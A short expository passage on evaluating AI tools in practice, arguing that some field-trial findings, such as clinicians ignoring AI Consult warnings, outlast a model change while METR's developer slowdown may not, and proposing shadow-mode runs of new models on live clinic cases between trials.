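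Some findings from a field trial should still hold after the model it tested is replaced. If clinicians ignored good warnings from GPT-4o until somebody coached them, they may well ignore better warnings from its successor. The 19% slowdown that METR measured, by contrast, depended on tools that programmers have since replaced, and METR does not expect it to hold for newer ones. A developer could run occasional field trials for each important use and, between trials, replay recorded cases to check every new model.

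In Penda's comparison group, AI Consult reviewed each record but did not show clinicians its signals. A clinic could run a new model the same way on live cases and learn within days how its warnings differ from the old model's, without risk to patients. The clinic would still need a trial to find out whether clinicians act on the new warnings and whether their patients are better off.
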